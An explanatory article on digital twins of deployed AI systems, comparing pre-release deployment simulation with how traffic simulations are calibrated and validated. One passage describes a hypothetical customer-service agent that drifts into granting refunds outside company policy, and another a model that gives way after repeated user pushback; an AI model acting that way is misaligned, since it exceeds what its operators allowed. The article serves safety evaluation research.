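# Digital twins of deployed AI systems: whether a simulated replica can predict safety failures, and what traffic simulation shows about validating one

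## What would a digital twin of a deployed AI system be?

A digital twin is a computer simulation of one real system, such as a jet engine or a city's road network, that engineers keep up to date with data from that system while both are running. They can then try something on the simulation before doing it to the real system. The term has been used in aerospace since about 2010. Whether anyone could build one for an AI system in public use is a newer question.

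A company that has trained a new language model wants to know how it will behave with real users before releasing it. Its staff write many test questions, but users are less predictable than test writers and connect the model to software that nobody at the company has seen. There are also so many users that a fault that appears once in fifty thousand conversations may never show up in testing and then happen many times a day after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, that tests before release can be too narrow and too unlike ordinary use, and that developers end up "surprised by safety failures" once a model is out.

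One remedy would be to copy the whole deployment, including the model and everything around it in use, substitute something for the users, and count what goes wrong. Here, "replica" means any such copy. Only some replicas are digital twins, depending on the link between the copy and the original.

### Models, shadows and twins

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter in a US National Academies report, reprints an early NASA definition of a digital twin as a simulation of a vehicle that uses physical models, sensor readings and the history of the fleet to "mirror the life of its flying twin". The report's committee wanted a definition that would also fit tumours, farms and cities. Under its definition, a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, keeps taking in data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions. The committee puts most weight on the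 two-way link between them, in which data from the real system update the simulation and the simulation's results change what happens to the real system.

*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) had already used this distinction to sort the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. The International Society of Automation defines a digital model as one that exchanges no data automatically with its original. A digital shadow automatically receives data from the original, and a digital twin also automatically sends data back. For example, a junction simulation that an engineer built from last year's traffic survey is a digital model. It becomes a shadow if she connects it to the detectors in the road, and a twin if its results then automatically retime the traffic lights.

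People use the term "digital twin" loosely. Kritzinger and Karner found plenty of published work on digital models and digital shadows but little on true digital twins. Several experts told the National Academies' committee that the term has no agreed definition.

ISA's definition above requires an automatic flow in both directions between the simulation and the real system, while the committee's allows a person to carry the result back. The committee's also allows the loop to run slowly, as when engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight and then plan its maintenance. This looser reading suits AI better, because the decision is often whether to release a model, and it would be odd to leave that to the simulation. On that reading, a digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, updated from that system's data while both run, whose results can inform decisions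 about it. The regular updating is called synchronisation. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" uses an unreleased model to regenerate the next reply in recent real conversations. It draws on a sample of past traffic and is not synchronised with the live service, so it is a replica but not a digital twin.

An unreleased model has no deployment to copy, so the replica copies the previous model's deployment with the new model swapped in. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) leaves room for this by allowing a twin's original to be a "planned asset". But the data still come from people who were talking to the old model, and the more the new model differs, the less useful those data are.

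### Near relations

Several other practices around a release resemble a twin. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It allows comparison between models but isn't tied to any one deployment. In a staged rollout, the company gives a new version to some users before the rest. The Next Web's *Facebook built a powerful AI model to simulate entire social media networks* (2020) mentions that Facebook makes its changes in batches. A rollout provides excellent evidence because it involves real use, but failures can harm the people in the first batch. A shadow deployment, which is unrelated to a digital shadow, sends a copy of live requests to the new version and logs its answers while users still see answers from the old version.

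A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for them. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation in one for technical proof that the product is safe. In computer security, where the term comes from, a sandbox is a closed-off space where an untrusted program can run with few permissions. A replica usually needs this kind of sandbox to contain the model's mistakes, but a sandbox is not a replica unless it has realistic contents.

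Some of the writing that puts "digital twin" and "AI" together is about using simulations to train AI systems, rather than to replicate deployed ones. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026), for example, surveys simulations that produce training data for AI systems, which need not be deployed.

### Which parts a developer can copy

A deployed language model is one of many components in a system. A developer building a digital twin can duplicate some of the other components exactly but has to invent others.

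| Part of the deployment | What a replica can contain | Where the trouble lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training fixed | An exact copy | Replies vary from run to run, since the software usually picks words partly at random |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | An exact copy | Developers change it after release |
| Serving software, which passes text to the model and back | An exact copy, in principle | Test set-ups often run on different software |
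| Tools, such as web search or a code editor | The tool's program, with many of its results simulated | Results depend on websites, accounts and files that keep changing |
| Stored state, such as saved files and notes from earlier conversations | A snapshot | It starts to age at once, and much of it is private |
| Users | Recordings of past users, or simulated ones | A recorded user cannot answer a new reply |
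| Other AI agents | A copy if the developer has access to them, otherwise a simulation | Their owners may change them without notice |
| Monitoring | A copy of the automatic filters, with human reviewers simulated | Reviewers disagree with each other and get tired |

Tools pose the hardest of these problems. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding the exact state of the outside world may be infeasible, but that letting the unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to forecast. They instead use a second language model to simulate what the tool would have returned.

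Synchronisation matters most for stored state. A released model's weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them, but an agent that keeps notes on its work changes as the notes accumulate. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, illustrate this with a hypothetical customer-service agent that, over thousands of conversations, drifts into offering refunds outside company policy. A replica made from its original instructions would miss the drift. They propose that when monitoring picks up signs of drift, the operator should start a mirrored copy of the agent in a sandbox, test it on difficult cases, and use the results to correct the live agent. That copy would be a twin in the full sense, though so far it is only a proposal.

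Someone simulating a road network can take the lanes, speed limits and signal timings from the plans, and those parts of the copy are about as accurate as the plans. The drivers have to be simulated, because nobody can copy a driver. A replica of an AI system can run the actual model, whose behaviour is the thing in doubt, but its builder must simulate the people the model talks to and the world its tools reach. Running the actual model is a real advantage over traffic simulation, which relies on a theory of driver behaviour that may be wrong. But the advantage is easy to overrate. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what it reads, so mistakes in simulating the users lead to mistakes in predicting what the model will do.

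### Checking a replica: one junction

A few terms from simulation come up whenever people ask whether to trust a replica, and one set of traffic lights is enough to explain them. Suppose a town wants to know whether ten more seconds of green on the main road would shorten the morning queue.

An engineer simulates the junction. In her first run the queue reaches 12 cars, but a camera counted 20 on Tuesday. She makes the simulated drivers slower to pull away until the simulation also gives 20. Adjusting a simulation's parameters until its output matches measurements is called calibration. It is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the simulation is right, because it shows only that she could make the simulation match Tuesday's count. The real drivers may pull away briskly, and the queue may have been longer because a delivery van was blocking a lane.

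To validate the simulation, she needs data that wasn't used to build or tune it. She feeds in Thursday's arrivals without changing the parameters, then compares the simulated queue with Thursday's count. The National Academies' committee ties validation to a model's intended use. A good match on Thursday supports using the simulation to predict queues on ordinary weekdays. It doesn't support a forecast for a morning of heavy snow, and it provides very little support for one about collisions. The committee adds that a digital twin may need to be validated repeatedly, because the real system, the sensors and the simulation all keep changing.

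Fidelity is how closely the replica matches the real system in the respects that a given claim depends on. A traffic simulation used to study queues can draw its cars as grey boxes, but drawing them in more detail won't help if they all pull away too fast. As Singh and colleagues write, "fidelity is always fidelity to a claim," so nobody can call a replica faithful without specifying the claim. A replica that reproduces how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice may be worthless for predicting whether the same model would leak something from a company's email account if given access to it.

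The engineer can test the longer green in two ways. In an open-loop test, she replays Tuesday's recording, and every car arrives at its recorded time whatever the lights do. The arrivals are real, which is a major advantage, but the test can't show whether a shorter queue would lead more people to take the main road to work. In a closed-loop test, simulated drivers respond to the lights, so each change to the signals alters the traffic that arrives next. This test can show people changing routes, but any error in her assumptions about how they choose routes can also affect the results and grow with each round.

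Developers have the same choice when testing a language model. They can give the model the first part of a real conversation and grade its next reply, which is an open-loop test, like a shadow deployment. Or they can have a simulated user answer that reply and continue the conversation. Some failures need the second kind of test. If a model gives way only after a user has pushed back five times, testing a single reply to a polite opening question will not reveal the failure.

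### Facebook's WW

Facebook, now Meta, built a system with the same division of parts several years before OpenAI's work. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe WW, a scaled-down simulation of the social network in which bots take the place of users. The bots act on Facebook's real back-end code, which runs to several hundred million lines. They call this code directly instead of going through the user interface, and an isolation layer keeps them away from real users. The company's staff soon described WW as a twin. Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins*, coined "cyber-cyber" for software that simulates other software, drawing on the original's behaviour and feeding back into it.

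The early work concentrated on abuse. To study scams, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to train one bot to find suitable victims. The victims were simpler bots that followed written rules. Other bots tried only to break privacy rules, for instance by getting access to another bot's private photos. If one succeeded after a code change where it had always failed before, engineers would know that the change had introduced a privacy flaw. Facebook (2020) also mentions bots that try to buy guns or drugs.

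An adjustable layer between the bots and the platform limits what a bot can see and do. Engineers can vary it to test a restriction without rewriting the product, and an automatic search can look for restrictions that hinder scammers without affecting ordinary users. Mark Harman, a researcher on the project, compared this to city planners who watch simulated traffic and then add speed bumps (Smith, 2020, *Facebook builds bots so it can watch how they harass each other*).

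WW also looked for what its makers call social bugs, faults that appear only when many users interact. Crude bots were good enough to reveal some of these. When a community of bots sent each other messages at regular intervals, a drop in the number of messages sent could indicate a fault. Ahlgren and colleagues estimated that as many as 25% of the most damaging bugs in the live product were social, and that at least 10% of those suited this approach. Together, these estimates suggest it could catch about one in forty of the most damaging bugs, which is useful but well short of a general early-warning system.

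Harman told reporters that the bots needed only the "high-level statistical properties" of real users. Mike Cook, an AI researcher outside the company, was more sceptical in VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built to bug-test its platform* (2020). He compared the problem to judging games designed by an AI, where one has to accept that human behaviour can't be modelled and stick to what one can measure. He still thought that running bots on a copy of the network was a great way to find bugs, though not a new one. Cook's distinction between finding bugs and modelling people seems right, and it also applies to AI replicas. A bot that opens a private photo has exposed a real flaw even if it behaves nothing like a person, but predicting how often real people will find that flaw requires bots that behave like them.

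The checks that Facebook published bear mostly on the first sort of claim. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite of more than 40 tests of WW itself. Metamorphic testing is for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester compares related runs to check that their results are consistent with each other. For example, tightening a limit on scammers should not increase the number of victims. About half of the online tests were flaky, meaning they could pass on one run and fail on the next for no good reason. Running the simulation offline reduced that share to zero.

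*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) tied the simulation more closely to live data. It describes a tool that took records of real cases in which a user reported a post and Facebook acted on it. In WW, one bot then made a similar post, a second reported it, and a third played the human reviewer. The test passed if the platform took the same action as in the real case. The tool drew 2,464 candidate tests from 3 million records and kept 39. These passed 99.84% of the time, but the team had selected them for passing reliably. The gain in coverage is more informative, with the pool of candidates covering 24.1% of violation types on average, against 3.5% for the tests engineers had written by hand.

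All of this is evidence that the simulation runs dependably and that the platform's defences still work after a code change, but not that the simulation can forecast real outcomes. Validating a forecast would mean predicting, for example, how far a new restriction would cut real scams, introducing it, and comparing the prediction with the result. In 2020 Ahlgren and colleagues listed predicting real-world outcomes among their open problems, and a year later *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* still listed validating WW's results as a research challenge. Facebook may have made such comparisons privately, since it regards the details of its work against scammers as sensitive, but it does not seem to have published one. Traffic engineers have had detectors in the road for decades and routinely compare simulated traffic counts with real ones.

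## How does a traffic digital twin stay in step with the road?

Motorways are a good place to try a digital twin because many already have counters that record vehicles day and night. Switzerland's Federal Roads Office releases its counts every minute. Kušić, Schumann and Ivanjko (2023), in *A digital twin in transportation*, used these counts to run a twin of about 13 kilometres of the A1 at Geneva. The stretch includes a large interchange where roads from the city, the French border and the airport meet, and commuters from France fill it twice a day.

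The twin runs in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves each vehicle separately in quarter-second steps. A rule-based driver model, which is a short set of equations, sets each car's speed and lane. The model has only a few parameters, and they are easy to interpret, such as how many seconds to stay behind the car in front.

### One minute of data

Counters in each lane record how many vehicles pass, their average speed, and whether they are light or heavy. Every minute, a program fetches the latest figures and sends them to the simulation through SUMO's control interface, which lets outside software read and change a simulation while it runs.

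The simulation applies the figures through "calibrators", objects on the simulated road at the positions of the real counters. If a counter recorded 40 vehicles in the last minute, the calibrator adds four when only 36 pass in the simulation, or removes three when 43 do. The calibrator can also set a speed, so when real traffic at the counter slows from 110 km/h to 70, the simulated cars there slow down too.

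The name "calibrator" is a little misleading, because a SUMO calibrator doesn't change the driver parameters. The engineer at the junction calibrated her simulation by making its drivers slower to pull away, whereas a SUMO calibrator would have added more cars to the road.

Calibrators also tend to make up a shortfall late in the minute, which can send a bunch of cars down the road together. In a companion paper, *Building a Motorway Digital Twin in SUMO*, Kušić, Schumann and Ivanjko reduce this bunching by running a steady background flow past the calibrators, which then only have to trim it or top it up.

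### Ramps without counters

The Geneva data cover six flows, one in and one out on each of the three main roads. No counter measures the flows on the model's four entry ramps and two exit ramps, or on the links inside the interchange. The team's own program, the Dynamic Flow Calibrator, estimates these flows using the rule that every vehicle that enters must also leave. That gives ten equations for sixteen unknown flows, so many sets of flows fit the counts.

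In one part of the model, northbound traffic passes an exit, then an entry, then a counter. Suppose that 48 vehicles a minute reach the exit and the counter records 50. (These numbers are invented, and the real program has to estimate the 48 as well.) If 10 vehicles leave, 38 stay on, and 12 must join to make 50. The count would be the same for any other combination in which two more vehicles join than leave.

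| Leave at the exit | Stay on between the ramps | Join at the entry | Pass the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| 20 | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The counts show only that two more vehicles join than leave. To choose between the rows, the team used GPS traces and Google's live traffic map to rate by hand, from one to ten, how busy each uncertain flow should be in each of eight parts of the day. The program works out the range of values each flow could take without any flow becoming negative, then picks the workable solution closest to those ratings.

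If it picks the middle row, about a fifth of the vehicles should leave, so each vehicle that reaches the exit has a 0.2 chance of taking it. The program recalculates these chances every minute, but each vehicle keeps the ones in force when it entered the simulation. Otherwise, a car stuck in a jam could change its route because of figures meant for later traffic.

Now suppose the bottom row was the true one. The twin still gets the count at the end exactly right, but it has ten vehicles a minute too many between the ramps and ten too few merging at the entry, where a jam is likely to start.

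### Trying out a speed limit

Kušić and colleagues want operators to use the twin to choose speed limits. Lowering the limit upstream of a jam slows the arrival of cars, which can help the jam clear, but a badly placed limit on a fast road is dangerous. The software would save the twin's current state and start several copies from it, each with a different limit. The copies would run faster than real time, and the limit with the best predicted traffic would be posted on the real motorway.

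Using the twin to choose speed limits is only a concept. The team tested whether the twin could follow the traffic and left choosing limits to future work. They had no data on the limits in force, so they assumed 120 km/h on the main sections all day. Under the International Society of Automation's strict definition, they tested a digital shadow rather than a digital twin, because nothing flows back to the road automatically.

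Operators elsewhere had already used simulation in this way. Traffic Technology Today describes a system that went live in March 2013 on 20 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego, with live simulation to help managers compare responses such as retiming traffic lights. World Highways' *California traffic management system using simulation has successful trial* reports a test in which automatically triggered simulations determined the response to an incident on the freeway. The test shows that live simulation can guide what happens on the road, but its forecasts are hard to check. Managers can compare the forecast for the plan they used with the traffic that followed, but they can't find out how the rejected plans would have done.

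### What the updates could not fix

Kušić and colleagues compared the twin with the real motorway on Thursday 24 March 2022. The simulated flows followed the real ones closely through both peaks, and the hourly outflows all had GEH statistics below 5, which traffic engineers usually count as a good match. But the minute-by-minute updates had several limitations.

The team left out some minor ramps because there were no data for them, so the ramps in the model had to carry extra traffic. At the eastern inflow, the calibrators completely missed sudden surges, which may have come from traffic lights in the city, and added the extra vehicles over the following minutes. Calibrators also can't insert a vehicle where there is no safe gap, so if a jam reaches a counter, the twin may be unable to add all the cars the counter recorded. The twin may therefore fall behind when the road is congested,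 which is when operators need it most.

More counters and better calibrators would help with all of that, but not with the simulated drivers, whose parameters were mostly SUMO's defaults. The team varied the gaps between cars and a few other settings, but they state that calibrating the driver model was not their aim.

The good match at the outflows is weak evidence that the program simulates drivers well. The outflow counts are among the six flows that the program uses to assign routes, so it chooses routes partly to make the outflows match. Nearly every car that enters a motorway also leaves it within the hour, however it is driven. Driving style matters more when the road is nearly full, and Kušić and colleagues found their largest errors at peak hours, when congestion held up the simulated cars.

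### A city and a corridor

Weger, Trabert and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlocal urban NO2 hotspot modeling driven by microscopic traffic data*, used SUMO to simulate traffic across all of Leipzig and estimate exhaust pollution street by street. Simulating every movement of every car in a city takes too much computing, so their model updates a vehicle only at certain events, such as reaching a junction. Data from detectors at 63 sites correct the model every five minutes.

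In one test week in 2025, simulated flows across those sites were 3% too low and speeds were 5% too low. In another, they were 6% and 7% too low. These are good figures, but they come from the places where the calibrators were operating, so they are a poor guide to streets without detectors. The team chose weeks with above-average reporting, but detectors across the city-wide area still supplied only 58% of the possible readings in the first week and 45% in the second. Software fills some of the gaps with estimates from earlier readings, and these estimates make up about 10% of the Leipzig data.

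Weger and colleagues also had a more independent check: nitrogen dioxide readings from two official stations. Pollution estimates based on the simulated traffic matched these readings better overall than estimates from a fixed emissions inventory, most clearly in a narrow street that traps fumes. Wind and chemistry also affect the readings, so the comparison tests the traffic model only indirectly.

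*Development of a Connected Corridor Real-Time Data-Driven Traffic Digital Twin Simulation Model* (2021) describes a smaller system, partly funded by the City of Atlanta. The system receives traffic volumes as six-minute totals, and updates on the state of the traffic lights at rates from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. The simulated lights can therefore change almost exactly when the real ones do, but the timing of the simulated cars is less certain because a six-minute total doesn't record when each car arrived. The twin continuously estimates current conditions, including travel times, energy use and emissions.

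### Tracking and forecasting

These systems have mostly demonstrated tracking, which means matching current traffic as fresh measurements come in. Forecasting means running the simulation ahead of the measurements, with nothing to correct it. A twin can track well even if its driver model is wrong.

Imagine a merge where 59 vehicles arrive each minute. The real merge can handle 60, so traffic keeps moving. The simulated drivers leave slightly too much space, so the simulated merge handles only 57, and a queue grows by two vehicles a minute. If software resets the queue from measurements every minute, the twin is never more than two vehicles out, and nobody is likely to notice. If it runs half an hour ahead without correction, it predicts a queue of 60 vehicles on a road that is flowing freely. (The Geneva twin might not do even that well at tracking, because its calibrators work where traffic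 enters, and a false queue in the middle could persist.)

Choosing a speed limit depends even more on the driver model. A limit affects traffic only through how drivers respond to it, so the forecast depends directly on the default settings that the Geneva test did little to check.

In *DynaMIT2.0*, Lu, Pereira and colleagues (2015) measured both tracking and forecasting. Their system estimates current traffic on Singapore's expressways from 650 sensors and then predicts the next 15 minutes. They tried four methods of keeping it in step with real traffic. Two adjusted only the number of trips between each pair of places, and two also adjusted drivers' route choices and the properties of the roads. To adjust the trips, each method used either least squares, which finds the closest fit to the current counts, or a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a running estimate. The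 table gives the typical error in the sensor counts as a share of the average count.

| Method | Now | 5 minutes ahead | 10 minutes ahead | 15 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips only, least squares | 15.0% | 20.6% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Trips only, Kalman filter | 16.2% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Trips by least squares, plus routes and roads | 14.0% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| Trips by Kalman filter, plus routes and roads | 15.5% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 19.7% |

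Every method did worse at forecasting than at tracking. The least-squares methods were better than the others at tracking but worse at forecasting, probably because they fitted the latest counts so closely that they also fitted random fluctuations, which had disappeared five minutes later. A developer who chose between these methods by how well they matched current traffic would therefore have picked the wrong one for forecasting. The main weakness of the experiment is that it used another simulator in place of the real expressways, and real drivers are probably harder to predict.

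A forecast also depends on how many cars are coming, which no counter can measure in advance, and this may matter more than the driver model. *Transport Predictive Solution* (Lymburn, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) describes a live simulation of Perth, Australia, that predicts traffic over the next hour. The team ran it offline on 2019 data and tuned settings such as drivers' reaction times. The match to the counts improved only slightly on average and got marginally worse on some afternoons. They had expected a small gain because they think getting the number of trips right matters more. The Singapore results fit this, since adjusting routes and roads in addition to trips cut the forecast error by less than one percentage point. But both teams scored their models on vehicle counts, which depend heavily on how many people are driving. A poor driver model would probably make a forecast of queue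 lengths worse by a larger amount.

A replica of an AI system could mislead its developer in the same way. If it takes in fresh conversations every day, its mix of topics will match that of the live service even if its simulated users are unrealistic. Their realism starts to matter when a new model gives a reply that no real user has seen, because a simulated user then has to answer it.

### Forecasts on real roads

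Published error figures are hard to find for simulations forecasting live traffic on real roads. A trial on Australia's Gold Coast from August 2016 to June 2017 was meant to produce some. It covered about a fifth of the metropolitan area at weekday peak hours and did not affect traffic management. Aimsun's *Gold Coast*, an account by the software's maker, gives no error figure but acknowledges that the quantity and quality of the incoming data strongly influenced the predictions. In iMOVE's *Forecasting short-term traffic conditions in real-time*, about a later project with the same software, an adviser at Queensland's transport department still calls real-time prediction "a desirable future capability".

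PATREC (2020), a transport research centre in Perth, forecast traffic without a simulation by training machine-learning models on past traffic data. At peak times, the models' average error was about 9% for predictions 15 minutes ahead and just over 10% for 75 minutes ahead. That accuracy would be hard for a simulation to match on an ordinary morning, though it can't be compared directly with the Singapore figures, which use a different measure of error.

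The usual argument for simulation is that it can handle unusual traffic. Lu and colleagues argue that methods based on past data work well when the past contains something similar, whereas a simulation can represent a situation with little precedent, such as a crash that blocks three lanes of five. In such a case, the forecast depends more on the driver model, and the model is harder to tune. According to iMOVE's *AI-assisted calibration of real-time Perth traffic simulation*, settings tuned on historical patterns limit how well the Perth model can respond to unexpected changes. Retuning them live would help, but each simulated hour takes one to five minutes to run and tuning requires many runs, so simple approaches to live retuning are not yet feasible.

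## How are traffic simulations checked against sensor data?

Most checks on a traffic simulation compare the number of vehicles that passed a real counter with the number that passed the same point in the simulation. Engineers need a measure that works on both busy and quiet roads to score a whole network this way. The difference between the two counts doesn't work, because 50 extra vehicles an hour is trivial on a motorway but a lot on a side street. Percentage error doesn't work either, because a 50% error is serious on a motorway but may be only three cars on a farm track.

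### The GEH statistic

The usual compromise is the GEH statistic, which takes its name from the initials of Geoffrey E. Havers. If m is the simulated flow and c is the counted flow, then

GEH = √( 2(m − c)² / (m + c) )

The GEH statistic compares simulated and counted hourly traffic flows. A perfect match scores 0, and engineers usually accept anything below 5. Suppose a counter records 1,200 vehicles in an hour and the simulation produces 1,560. Squaring the difference of 360 and doubling it gives 259,200, and dividing that by the sum of the two flows, 2,760, gives 93.9. The square root is 9.7, so the simulation fails at that counter.

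The formula allows bigger percentage errors on quieter roads. A simulation can have 56 vehicles too many on a road that carries 100 an hour and still score below 5. The limit is 229 too many on a road that carries 2,000 an hour, which is about 11%.

The score also depends on the unit of time, which is easy to overlook. The table shows the same 30% error over three periods.

| Period | Counted | Simulated | GEH |
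|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 20 | 26 | 1.25 |
| One hour | 1,200 | 1,560 | 9.7 |
| One day | 28,800 | 37,440 | 47.5 |

The limit of 5 is meant for hourly flows. Multiplying the simulated and observed flows by 60 multiplies the score by the square root of 60, or about 7.7, so the same limit is much looser for one-minute counts. A simulation that sent 49 cars past a counter in one minute would pass even if the real counter had recorded 20.

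A GEH score also depends on whether flow is counted per lane or for the whole road, so it means little without the unit. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) recommends a score of 3 or lower in its *Throughput*, but for flow measured in vehicles per hour per lane. If a three-lane motorway carries 4,500 vehicles an hour and the simulation produces 4,845, the whole road scores 5.05, just over the conventional limit of 5. Divided evenly among the lanes, the same traffic scores 2.9 and meets the Texas recommendation.

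### Geneva's scores

Kušić and colleagues used hourly flows for the Geneva motorway twin, so the usual limit applies to their scores. They scored the traffic leaving on each of the three main roads in every hour of one Thursday. Only five of the 72 scores were above 3, and the highest was 4.1, for northbound traffic between 8 and 9 p.m. They attribute the highest scores to congestion at peak hours, but this explanation fits only loosely, because all five scores above 3 were for hours in the early afternoon or after 6 p.m.

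The team did not score the inflows, which the calibrators had forced to match the real counts almost exactly. Scoring them would have doubled the number of passes without testing anything. The outflows are a better test, though still not an independent one. For a stricter test, the team could have withheld one outflow counter's data from the twin and compared those readings with the twin's simulated counts at the same location.

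The trial also covered only one day. The team's hand-set ratings for the uncounted ramps may not suit other days, since the team acknowledges that traffic distribution varies by day of the week. Testing on a Saturday in the ski season would have been more informative than testing on a second Thursday.

### From an average day to a real one

The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) 2004 guidelines for traffic simulation had analysts tune a simulation to an average day and compare it with fixed targets. Simulated travel times had to be within 15% or one minute of the real ones, whichever was greater, and there were also targets for GEH scores. The 2019 version dropped the average day, the travel-time target and GEH, according to a comparison in TxDOT's *FHWA Traffic Analysis Toolbox, Volume III (2019) Requirements*.

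FHWA's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2019) draws on consultations with more than two dozen experts to explain why many simulations were poor at showing how jams form and clear. Before 2004, analysts often had little data beyond vehicle counts from a few large roads, so they borrowed methods from long-range travel forecasting and tried to match average counts. By 2019 they could get detailed data on how traffic changes through the day, but they often ignored it.

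Averages can also describe traffic that never occurred. Suppose a crash on Monday lengthens a 20-minute trip to 40 minutes, and on Tuesday there is no crash. The average is 30 minutes, which matches neither day. To reproduce it, an analyst would have to simulate a milder crash that never happened.

The experts also complained that many studies left out crashes and bad weather, which put some projects at a disadvantage. A scheme to clear crashes faster shows no benefit in a simulation without crashes, so it loses out to a plan to widen the road. The experts wanted to get rid of subjective tests too, such as "to the analyst's satisfaction", a phrase in the old guidelines that had led to disputes. Readers had mistaken some of the guidelines' worked examples for official requirements.

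Under the 2019 guidelines, the analyst starts by collecting data from many days. TxDOT's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* calls for at least 100. Software then sorts the days into clusters with similar demand, weather and incidents. For example, wet days with crashes might form one cluster and quiet dry days another. In each cluster that matters to the project, the analyst finds the real day closest to the cluster's average, called the representative day. The analyst then tunes a separate version of the simulation to each representative day until it meets four criteria.

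### Four criteria on one morning

All four criteria compare the simulation's error with the ordinary variation between real days. The invented figures below are travel times in minutes along one route, for a cluster of five days. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how widely travel times vary across the five days at each time of day.

| Trip starts | Other four days | Representative day | σ | Simulation | Error |
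|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5 | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| 7:15 | 12.5, 13.5, 14.5, 15.5 | 14 | 1 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| 7:30 | 15, 17, 19, 21 | 18 | 2 | 19 | +1 |
| 7:45 | 13, 15, 17, 19 | 16 | 2 | 17 | +1 |
| 8:00 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 15 | 2 | 16.5 | +1.5 |
| 8:15 | 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 | 11 | 1 | 11.5 | +0.5 |

The two-sigma band is a check for large errors. It extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the representative day's values, and 95% of the simulated values must fall inside it. If there are fewer than 20 time intervals, one value may fall outside. At 7:15 the band runs from about 12 to 16 minutes, so the simulated value of 15.5 minutes is inside. The other five values are also inside their bands, so the simulation passes this check.

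The one-sigma band is half as wide, and two-thirds of the values must fall inside it. At 7:15 it runs from 13 to 15 minutes, so 15.5 is outside, but the other five values are inside. The simulation must also be inside the band at two critical times, so that it can't pass by being accurate only when the road is quiet. The first is 7:30, when the trip on the representative day is longest. The second is the time with the next longest trip that isn't adjacent to the first, which excludes 7:45 and leaves 8:00. The simulation is inside the band at both times, so it passes.

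FHWA calls the next criterion bounded dynamic absolute error. The analyst averages the errors, ignoring their signs, and gets 1.0 minute. The limit is the average gap between the representative day and the other real days. At 7:00 the other days differ from it by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 minutes, an average of 1 minute. The averages at the six times are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the limit is 1.5 minutes. On average, the simulation is closer to the representative day than the other real days are, so it passes this criterion too.

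The simulation fails on bounded dynamic systematic error. For this criterion the analyst keeps the sign of each error, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the limit is a third of the previous one, or 0.5 minutes. The simulated trips were too slow at all six times, so nothing cancels out, the average error is still 1.0 minute, and the analyst has to go back to tuning. Over 6,000 drivers, a consistent error of one minute adds up to 100 hours of delay that didn't happen, which could change the answer if the simulation is meant to show whether a new lane is worth the money. TxDOT's own worked example, with twelve time intervals, also meets the other criteria and fails this one.

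These criteria are better than a fixed 15% because they adjust for how predictable a road is, but they depend heavily on how the days are clustered. If an analyst puts calm and chaotic days in the same cluster, the standard deviations grow, the bands widen, and a poor simulation can pass.

Analysts also use the criteria to decide when to stop tuning, so a simulation that meets them is calibrated but not yet validated. TxDOT's *Calibration* lists validation as a separate step, and many projects never reach it. FHWA's *Review of Calibration Methodologies*, a chapter of a 2020 report, cites a 2011 survey in which 19% of practitioners did not calibrate their models. Of those who did, only 55% followed steps from a manual rather than their own experience. The chapter also notes that without a second set of data, calibration and validation become a single task.

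A model that fits the data used to calibrate it may fit a second set of data less well. FHWA describes a model of a network with 160 intersections that its builders calibrated to high accuracy, first on traffic counts, then on speeds, then on travel times, and finally on all three together. Validation was only partly successful, and the builders suspected that the pattern of demand had changed with the season.

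### Barcelona at several scales

Different measures can give very different impressions of the same simulation. In *Getting Real*, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2021) simulated a full weekday of car traffic in the dense core of Barcelona, with about two million trips on 2,500 kilometres of road. He estimated the trips from mobile-phone records and travel surveys. The paper calls the model a digital twin, although the model uses no live data.

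The broadest measure was average trip duration, which was 23.5 minutes in surveys and within about ten seconds of that in the simulation. The simulation also reproduced the daily pattern of departures, with peaks in the morning and early evening. It had slightly too few trips at the busiest times, probably because the simulated streets were so full that some cars could not enter. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because travel surveys were also used to estimate the trips.

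The real traffic counts came from 488 permanent counting stations. The simulated and real counts had an R² of 0.81, where 1 would mean that a plot of one against the other formed an exact straight line. Engineers usually consider anything above 0.8 good. But only 38% of the roads with counters had a GEH score (a measure of the gap between simulated and real counts) below 5, and the usual target is 85%.

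These results are compatible. A ring road carries so much more traffic than a side street that a simulation can get a high R² largely by making the big roads busy and the small ones quiet. The average trip time can be right if some trips are too long and others too short. GEH compares simulated and measured traffic on each road separately, and on most roads the two were far apart.

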